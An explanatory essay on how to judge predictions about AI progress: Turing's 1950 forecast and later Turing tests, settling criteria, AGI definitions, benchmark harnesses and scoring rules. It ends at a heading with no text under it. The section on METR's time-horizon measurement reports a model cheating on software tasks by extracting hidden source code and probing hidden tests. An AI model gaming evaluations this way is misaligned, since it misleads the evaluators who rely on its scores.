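# Dated and vague predictions about AI progress, and how to judge them

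## What a prediction about AI says: event, date and probability

People have forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) for as long as the field has existed. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish dates for machines that converse, write software or match people across most mental work, and governments and investors read those dates when they plan. The forecasts differ greatly in how much they commit their authors to. A *dated prediction* is a claim that a stated event will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, by a stated date. A *vague prediction* is a claim whose event, date or likelihood is too loose for any outcome to count clearly against it. Two invented examples:

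- "AI will transform work in the coming decades."
- "There is a 70% chance that an AI does X by 31 December 2027."

X is an achievement that anyone could recognise, such as scoring at least 90% on a named benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks).

If hours, wages and job titles in 2045 look much as they did in 2025, whoever made the first claim can answer that the decades are not over. If nearly every office worker has software draft letters and nothing else has changed, that can also pass for a transformation. The claim excludes only a future in which AI leaves work unchanged indefinitely, and few readers expected that anyway. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe a prediction as something that "constrains our expectation of the future", and the first claim barely meets that standard.

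The claim "there is a 70% chance that an AI will do X by 31 December 2027" can be checked on a set date, when X either has or hasn't happened. Neither outcome alone proves the claim wrong, because it also implies a 30% chance that X won't happen by then. Without the percentage, the claim would be wrong if X hadn't happened by the deadline. The percentage fixes in advance how much each outcome should count. If X doesn't happen in time, the author has done worse than someone who said 40% and better than someone who said 99%. Scoring formulas turn that ranking into numbers.

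### The parts of a prediction

A complete prediction has an event, a date, a probability and a judge, who decides after the date has passed whether the event happened. Forecasters who want to avoid disputes over that decision write *settling criteria* in advance. These rules state what counts as the event, when it must happen by, and who decides. Forecasting sites call them resolution criteria.

A prediction can lack any one of these parts even when the others are clear. Armstrong and Sotala accept as checkable, as stated, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The forecast has an event and a date but no probability, and the Turing test has enough versions that a strict judge would want to know which one Kurzweil meant. The "Omega point" that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber placed in 2040 is a worse case, because a reader has to study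 the paper to find out what would count as one.

They recommend extracting whatever checkable claim a loose claim contains, without strengthening or weakening it to suit one's own side, though often little remains. For example, Bruce Edmonds argued from mathematical results that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. The observable implications of this argument still allow for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, even though the argument sounds like a proof against AI.

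### Three percentages that look alike

The prediction "There is a 70% chance that by 31 December 2027 AI systems will write at least 90% of the new code at a certain company" contains two percentages. The 90% is a threshold that forms part of the event, so if AI's share of the new code on that day is 75%, the event did not happen. The 70% is the forecaster's confidence that the event will happen. For other thresholds, the same forecaster might give other probabilities, such as a 95% chance that AI systems will write at least half the code and a 20% chance that they will write at least 99%.

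A threshold can also be stated without a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, proposes that planners revise their assumptions once AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. The 50% is a share of AI research and doesn't indicate whether or when AI systems will reach that level.

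A percentage can also describe a range of dates. A forecaster whose 80% range for X runs from 2029 to 2045 thinks there is an 80% chance that X happens in those years. The other 20% covers X happening earlier, later or never. If she puts 10% before 2029 and 10% after 2045 or never, her probability that X happens by the end of 2045 is 90%, so quoting her as "80% by 2045" is wrong.

### Turing's forecast of 1950

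Readers can easily mistake one kind of percentage for another in a famous early forecast by the British mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and it does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as when the man played.

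In 1950, Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with about a billion bits of storage to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the computer from the human after five minutes of questioning.

The event is unusually precise for its time. It includes a task, a duration, a type of interrogator, a size of machine and a ceiling of 70%, where blind guessing would give 50%. The date is about 2000, a lead time (the distance between forecast and event) of half a century. The paper names no judge, but it does give a method, which is to wait until the end of the century and run the experiment, as only that could properly support the view. The prediction has no probability, since the 70% describes the interrogator's accuracy and not the author's confidence in the forecast. His only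 expression of confidence is "I believe", which could mean 55% or 95%. A miss would count only slightly against his judgement if he meant 55%, but would be a serious error if he meant 95%.

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he calculated that at this rate sixty people working for fifty years could fill the billion digits, if they threw nothing away. But he took the fifty years as given and solved for the number of workers, so the calculation supports the feasibility of the project more than the date.

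The same paper also contains looser claims. It predicts that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This prediction has a date, but the paper gives no way to measure educated opinion. The paper also expresses the hope that machines will "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but gives no date.

Later writers have changed the 70% figure into several other predictions. A student newspaper article, The Dartmouth's *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999), gave the interrogator only a 30% chance of being right, which would require a machine far more convincing than the human beside it. Strickland (2008), in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, reported on a contest in which programs tried to pass by fooling 30% of the judges, so the forecast's upper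 limit had become the test's pass mark. Armstrong and Sotala paraphrase the forecast once as a 30% pass rate by 2000 and once simply as the claim that an AI will pass the test by 2000. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the five-minute, 70% figure is part of a prediction about the year 2000, not the test's criterion.

### What happened by 2000, and afterwards

Early in 2000, Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner contest, an annual competition for conversational programs, with six programs and four people as the hidden partners. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), the interrogators were right 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, concluded that this result and the lack of serious competitors disconfirmed the forecast. That conclusion holds even though the forecast concerned what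 would be *possible* and a contest tests only the programs that people enter, because the five-minute result missed the forecast by 21 points and no better program was in sight.

James Moor, the philosopher who coordinated the contest, also made a forecast that weekend, telling The Dartmouth that it would be "a long, long time" before a program fooled someone after a five-minute conversation. Programs did so in controlled tests about 25 years later. Nobody can score his forecast, because "a long, long time" has no definite length.

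Jones and Bergen (2026) ran those tests and reported them in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time and then chose which was human. Some of the programs were large language models, which are systems trained to produce text. Some of these models received a "persona" prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. They then ran a further study with fixed fifteen-minute games. The table compares their results with those of 2000; a figure of 70% or less is within Turing's ceiling.

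| Program | Minutes | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner contest, 2000 | 5 | 91% |
| Loebner contest, 2000 | 15 | 93% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5 | 79% |
| ELIZA | 5 | 77% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 5 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 5 | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 | 27% |
| ELIZA | 15 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 15 | 44% |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 | 41% |

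Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard than the 1950 forecast does, requiring that interrogators do no better than chance. Across both groups combined, GPT-4.5 without a persona failed that standard but met the forecast's, because interrogators identified the human only 64% of the time. Among the undergraduates alone the figure was 72%, which is too high to meet the forecast's standard. With the persona, the same model easily met both standards, since interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the actual human.

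*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that none of the implementations it reviews followed Turing's instructions, because all of them limited the length of the game and he never set a limit. This is a fair reading of the test but not of the forecast, which specifies five minutes. The paper makes a better objection that interrogators had to divide their five minutes between two conversations. The fifteen-minute games largely avoid this problem, since even half of fifteen minutes is more than five.

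The late success is open to doubt on two points, storage and the "average interrogator". The tested version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, about four hundred for every binary digit that Turing allowed, so a strict judge could say that the event has still not occurred. ELIZA, which would fit into Turing's machine many times over, came within three points of the ceiling among the paid online participants, but it might not have done so in 2000. Many people in the recent study chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI, an impression that depends on having met modern chatbots.

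On any reasonable reading, then, the forecast missed its date, and something very like its event arrived roughly twenty-five years late.

### Why a date and a number matter to someone who must act

A ministry that needs eighteen months to bring a rule into force, and wants it ready before X, can use a dated prediction to work out when to start. If the predicted date is 31 December 2027, it needed to start by the end of June 2026. A prediction that X will happen in "the coming decades" doesn't give it a start date. The probability helps the ministry decide whether to prepare now. If preparation costs 10 million and would save 50 million should X happen, it pays on average when the chance of X is above 20%. At 70%, the expected saving is 35 million. At 10%, it is 5 million, so the ministry would do better to wait.

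Sarma and colleagues warn against relying so heavily on the numbers. They want planners to use forecasts to lay out scenarios. Defence planners do this for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also cite a survey of AI researchers in which the date depended heavily on the event. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A budget based on one date would be badly wrong for the other. They also point out that an official can't learn from a forecast of 20% whether her own policy would change the figure, which is a reason to ask for conditional forecasts ("if we do A, how likely is B?").

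They also recommend triggers, which are observable developments that prompt planners to revisit their assumptions, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own. A trigger needs no date or probability, but it does need a well-defined event and someone to judge whether it has happened. Triggers work only when there is enough time to react afterwards. The ministry with its eighteen months cannot wait for X to happen, so it has to rely on someone's estimate of when it will.

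A failed prediction is also useful if it was definite enough to be proved wrong. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, registered in advance their prediction that a language model would fail a Turing test in Finnish. They had good reasons: little Finnish text is available for training, everyday Finnish differs sharply from the written language, and earlier studies had found that even people who grew up among majority Finns had difficulty imitating them. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. Interrogators were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The sample is small, and its margin of error allows for a true success rate of about two in three. Still, the prediction failed by the standard they had set, and they could partly explain why. Interrogators often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and judgements based on language were wrong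 more often than right.

One wrong prediction can be enough to correct a belief, but judging a forecaster takes a series of predictions and something to compare them with. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. A *baseline* is a simple rival forecast, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", used to measure a forecaster's skill. A *superforecaster* is someone researchers or organisers have selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Sarma and colleagues find that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most mental work.

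## Fixing the event, the deadline and the judge

A forecaster's record consists of questions that somebody has settled, and nobody could settle "AGI within ten years" as it stands. Decision analysts, who help companies and governments choose under uncertainty, test whether a question is clear enough by imagining that they put it to a clairvoyant who sees the whole future. The question passes if she can answer it without asking what they meant.

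Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) call this the clairvoyance test in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, which they wrote at SRI International for analysts who interview experts and turn their judgement into probabilities. Their example of a quantity that fails the test is the "price of wheat in 1980". The clairvoyant would need to know how much wheat, what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether the analyst wants the buying or the selling price. She could give the closing price of 10,000 bushels at the Chicago Commodity Exchange on 30 June 1980. That version still omits the kind of wheat, presumably because the exchange's rules would specify it.

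Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, later let the clairvoyant see every future newspaper and instrument reading, but not make judgements. She can therefore look up any test score from 2036, but can't say whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, because that requires a judgement.

### Rewriting "AGI within ten years"

People who otherwise grade their predictions carefully also make vague forecasts about AGI. Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and he grades them a year later. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean-language essay on the report, points out that Benaich did not define AGI, so it is unclear what he will grade the prediction against.

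Suppose somebody claims in January 2027 that AGI will arrive within ten years. The deadline, 31 December 2036, is the easy part to fix, but writers get even deadlines wrong. One market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, was about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, "by 2025". In July 2024 the title changed to make the deadline the end of 2025 (Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*). AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That was five months before the new deadline, but nearly seven months too late if "by 2025" meant before that year began. A note in the description listed 2025 among the qualifying years, which clarified the deadline for traders who read it.

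The writer also has to choose which moment the deadline applies to. A company could finish a system in 2035, test it in secret and announce it in 2037. An early AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the date of the first public description of the system in a talk, press release or paper, which a judge can look up. The rule leaves out any system that stays secret, which might be the one a government most wants to know about.

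Defining the event is harder. If AGI means AI that matches humans at most tasks, people can argue over which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes. Forecasters and researchers use quite different definitions. Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, sets a standard for desk work only. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, forecasts an "automated coder" instead of AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI by the ability to learn.

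| What has to be true | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | Whether anyone uses them; a single stubborn task, such as plumbing, keeps the answer at "no" |
| AI does most economically valuable work at or above human level (Sarma and colleagues) | Cost; whether "most" refers to hours, wages or tasks |
| AI beats top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost (LEAP) | Physical work; the remaining tenth of the tasks |
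| AI does an AI company's coding in place of people (AI Futures Project) | Everything except code |
| AI can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | What the system can already do; what it costs to run |

These choices affect the forecast date. Lee gives a median of 2050 for AGI as LEAP defines it, and a 2028 forecast for the automated coder from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The 22-year gap can't all be attributed to the definitions, because different people made the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different dates. They also report that changing how the question is framed can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

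A definition still isn't a test. The early Metaculus question required one system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest, where programs did so badly in 2000;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
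- explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also had to be "unified", which excluded a bundle of specialised programs under one name. It had to be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. Together the tests leave out most of what an employer pays for, such as carrying a project through several months or learning a new job from colleagues. Metaculus acknowledged at the time that the bar was arguably somewhat low. The criteria were also less clear than they looked, and its administrators later had to explain how they interpreted the Loebner requirement, using transcripts of old contests as evidence. A later question has a harder conversation test, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. Judges have two hours to try to expose the machine, and can exchange images and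 audio as well as text.

The writer then needs testing conditions, a judge, a rule for what happens if the test can't take place, and a probability. An invented version of the finished prediction might read:

"There is a 40% chance that, by 31 December 2036, a single AI system open to outside testers will match or beat the median professional on at least 90% of 300 desk-work tasks, at no more than five times the professional's fee. The five panel members named below, all from outside the AI companies, will write the tasks this year and keep them secret. Every December they will test the leading systems, which must work without human help, and decide by majority vote whether any has met this standard. If fewer than three members can serve, the prediction is void."

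The clairvoyant can answer this one, because she can look up the panel's decisions. But each phrase that makes the question answerable also leaves something out. The system could fail thirty tasks and still pass, even if those thirty are perhaps the ones that matter most to the economy. The list can't include jobs that don't exist yet. Secrecy stops companies from training on the tasks, but it also means that forecasters have to predict the result of a test they haven't seen. Whoever made the original claim may well object that this isn't what they meant by AGI, and it is better to learn that in 2027 than in 2036.

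### One model, several scores

Even a named test with a named threshold can give more than one result. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two best scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize had used two harnesses, which are programs that pass the game to the model and return its moves. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move.

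| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A prediction that Astra would reach 90% came true on one harness and failed on the other. With a threshold of 50%, the outcome on the Standard harness also depends on the effort setting. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it compares models from different companies under equal conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It keeps the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. Both are sensible things to measure, but a forecaster who wrote only "ARC-AGI-3" hasn't specified which harness counts.

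Journalists immediately mixed up scores from the two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still about eightfold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described in July how retained reasoning and condensed conversations raised its scores, so anyone writing a question in August had good reason to name the harness.

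Cheating causes a similar problem for the *time horizon*, a measure of AI ability from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate on software tasks, and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

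METR's usual method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% range from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and widens the range to between 13 hours and 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

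A prediction that the model's horizon would exceed 24 hours is therefore wrong by METR's standard method and right by the other two. If the criteria for settling the prediction specify the standard method, a judge would clearly have to answer "no". But that answer would rest on a figure that METR doesn't consider a robust measurement, and the same is true of the other two figures.

### Tests that vanish or break

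In a survey on AI progress in 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 participants how likely OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models were to rise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023 rated models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion, for which the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. Epoch AI, a research institute that analysed the results, lists the question as "N/A", and no forecast on it was scored. Because the question depended on one company's rating, it could not be settled after OpenAI dropped that rating, whether or not AI systems became much more persuasive that year.

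Participants in the same survey also forecast the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems whose solutions are tested automatically. Their median forecast was 88%, and the actual best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held the scores down, because the analyses then available put the error rate at 5–10%.

OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.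 Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Faulty tests lower a model's score, while problems it has already seen raise it. The forecasters' seven-point miss is weak evidence that they overestimated AI, because at least 16% of the benchmark's problems could mark a correct answer wrong. The question is still settled, because it was about the published score, which was 80.9%.

The survey also had smaller faults. Epoch AI changed the final figure for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The result for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, came from one model on only five of them, and better models may have gone untested. The question about AI companies' revenue was about annualised revenue, meaning current revenue projected over a year. Of the 33 participants who explained their forecasts, nine clearly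 used that meaning, two clearly used revenue for the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell. Epoch AI suspects that most read the question correctly, but a question that passes the clairvoyance test can still confuse some of the people answering it.

### Who decides

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is more precise than many, but OpenAI both wrote it and judged whether its system met it.

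Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A lenient judge could reply that interns need supervision and that the words "under human direction" allow for it. A strict judge would doubt that a system can do several days' work if it usually needs help within a single day. OpenAI's verdict may be fair, but no independent judge chose between those readings. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and unless it appoints someone else, it will also judge whether it has met that target.

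If an expert believes that his own decisions can affect the outcome, Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise the analyst to restructure the question until that influence disappears. A company forecasting its own product can affect the outcome by working faster and, if it is also the judge, by reading the criteria generously. The early Metaculus question had the same weakness, because it accepted a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers in place of a demonstration. The question's author and two AI experts of his choice settled disputes by majority vote.

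Forecasters can grade themselves reasonably well when they commit to a rule that could lower their scores. Benaich counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true, so he can't grade himself on the easiest one alone. By that rule, he gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous year, according to Lee.

Another approach is to forecast what a named person will say. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts in the field at 9%. The clairvoyant could settle this question just by searching Bostrom's future statements.

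But the forecast now concerns Bostrom as well as AI. The probability that he affirms AGI has two parts:

P(affirms) = P(AGI) × P(affirms, if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(affirms, if it doesn't)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 15%. She thinks Bostrom would publicly say AGI exists in 55% of the cases where it does and in 1% of the cases where it doesn't. She should then put the chance of his saying so at 0.15 × 0.55 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 9%. Quoting that 9% as her probability of AGI would understate it by six percentage points. She has to allow for the chance that Bostrom falls ill, prefers a different word or declines to commit himself.

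The choice of judge can also decide the answer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither man gave a definition or a test. If the tournament had named Brockman as judge, the question would have resolved "yes" more than three years before its deadline. The Olympiad market on Manifold also relied on named people, and would resolve "yes" if either of two judges accepted that an AI had succeeded. They had much less room for opinion, because a medal has a published threshold.

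### When the question closes and the matter stays open

A tightly worded question can resolve "yes" while the thing people cared about remains as uncertain as before. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra nearly reached one. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-world problems lack. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, which METR designed to track the automation of AI research. A high score doesn't show that AI can take over the research, because the tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely run in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

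Some forecasters expect this to happen to the stricter Metaculus question on AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether the system that settles that question will fall short of AGI. Its price stood at 76%, though with only a handful of traders, that is hardly evidence. Its author will settle the market by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI, so it relies on the kind of personal judgement that the Metaculus question's detailed criteria were supposed to replace.

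The opposite error is also possible. A company whose system does most office work has little reason to have it play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so an AGI question with that requirement could stay open because nobody has run the test. In either case, a newspaper that prints the forecast as "the date of AGI" leaves out the criteria readers need to interpret it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, described the trade-off in a class published by Edge (2015). Tournament questions must be rigorously resolvable, "which means they have to be micro", while the questions that people argue about are large. He proposed clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one. A cluster for "AGI within ten years" could combine a secret set of desk-work tasks, the cost of running the system, the share of software projects that companies complete without human programmers,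 and a yearly vote by a panel of economists. A fault in one of these would do limited damage. If the system passed every test but companies had not changed how they work, a planner would also learn more from that mixed result than from a single "yes".

Clusters don't help with questions that can't be resolved within a forecaster's lifetime. For these, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. This avoids waiting for the event, but forecasters who share a mistaken belief can score well because they predict each other accurately.

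Outside judges at least reduce the conflict of interest. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations independent of the AI companies test the systems, using hidden tasks that are replaced regularly, because leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. But outside judges may not be fully independent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. It also warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. A question writer who names METR as the judge should say what happens if METR can't publish.

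Once a prediction is in print, it is too late to add criteria for settling it, so a grader has to interpret the wording. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the predictions in a well-known 2024 essay, takes ambiguous claims as a careful reader would have understood them that year. This stops the essay's defenders from switching to a reading that later events have made safe. The grader still has to decide what a careful reader would have thought, and according to the scorecard, that decision affected its one verdict of "Wrong".

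Rules for voiding a question have to be set before anyone forecasts. They should cover a test that its owner withdraws or changes, a judge who can't serve, and a correction that arrives after the result, such as the one to OSWorld. Using a substitute is often better than voiding. The persuasion question, for example, could have named an outside test to use if OpenAI stopped publishing its rating. Voiding is fair only when the reason for it is unrelated to the answer. If companies tend to drop a risk category when their models are about to reach a higher level in it, voiding mostly removes questions that would have resolved "yes", and forecasters who predicted the higher level get no credit. Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that OpenAI had such a motive, but a rule written in advance would have made its motive irrelevant.

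## What a percentage adds to a word, and how it is scored

The criteria for settling a prediction let a judge decide whether the event happened, but they don't show how likely the forecaster thought it was. Many forecasters express that with a word such as "likely" or "possible". Intelligence analysts have argued about such words since the early 1950s, because the officials who read them have to decide whether to act.

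### Words that hide disagreement

In March 1951 a US intelligence report concluded that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had meant. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose estimates ranged from about 20% to 80%.

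The board members had agreed on a phrase but meant different probabilities by it, and nobody noticed until somebody asked for a number. If the government had planned to send help once the chance of an attack passed 50%, the members with the lowest and highest estimates would have used the same phrase to give it opposite advice.

In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to a 1979 history of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, cited in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the Chiefs had privately put the chance at about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good", but President Kennedy took it as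 favourable.

This evidence is weaker than Kent's. The 30% doesn't appear in the memorandum, and according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Chiefs were judging an earlier plan to land near the port of Trinidad. They also gave a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success, which a hurried reader could have mistaken for a judgment of the whole operation. Separate numbers for the landing and the uprising that had to follow it would have prevented that. If the Chiefs had given the landing a 75% chance and the uprising a 40% chance, a reader could have multiplied them to get 30%.

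Kent's remedy was a dictionary that matched phrases to odds. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and that readers wouldn't notice them anyway. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels of probability.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
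| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent's list has no phrase for a chance of 15%. Some of his colleagues laughed at the list or attacked it, so he gave up on printing it in every report. Official lists came later, such as the US Director of National Intelligence's 2015 list, which has seven steps and defines "even chance" as 45–55%. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) presents lists based on evidence of what people take the words to mean. Readers understood these lists better than the ones that American and British intelligence and the UN's climate panel were using.

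A dictionary helps only if writers use it. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the previous year's election, which printed a scale of fourteen terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The agencies wrote that they had "high confidence" or "moderate confidence". Strictly, confidence describes how good the basis for an estimate is, so "high confidence" does not mean "very probable". Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and hold that estimate with high confidence.

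### Two formulas

A number can also be scored. Suppose a forecaster states a probability q, and write o = 1 if the event happens and o = 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* for that forecast is the squared gap:

Brier score = (q − o)²

The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores, and lower is better. Some writers add the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so readers need to know which version a source uses before comparing scores.

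The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = ln(q) if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

The logarithmic score is zero at best and otherwise negative. Removing the minus sign turns it into a penalty, which is easier to compare with the Brier score.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
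| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The two scores rank these forecasts in the same order but penalize the lowest probabilities very differently. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% gets a barely worse Brier score than one who gave it 1%. Under the log score, the gap between them is as large as the gap between 10% and 100%. This difference matters for claims that an outcome is practically impossible, which people often make about AI. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong once gets an infinite log penalty, which no later success can offset. Both formulas apply to yes-or-no questions; a forecast that spreads its probability over a range of years needs a different formula.

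### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

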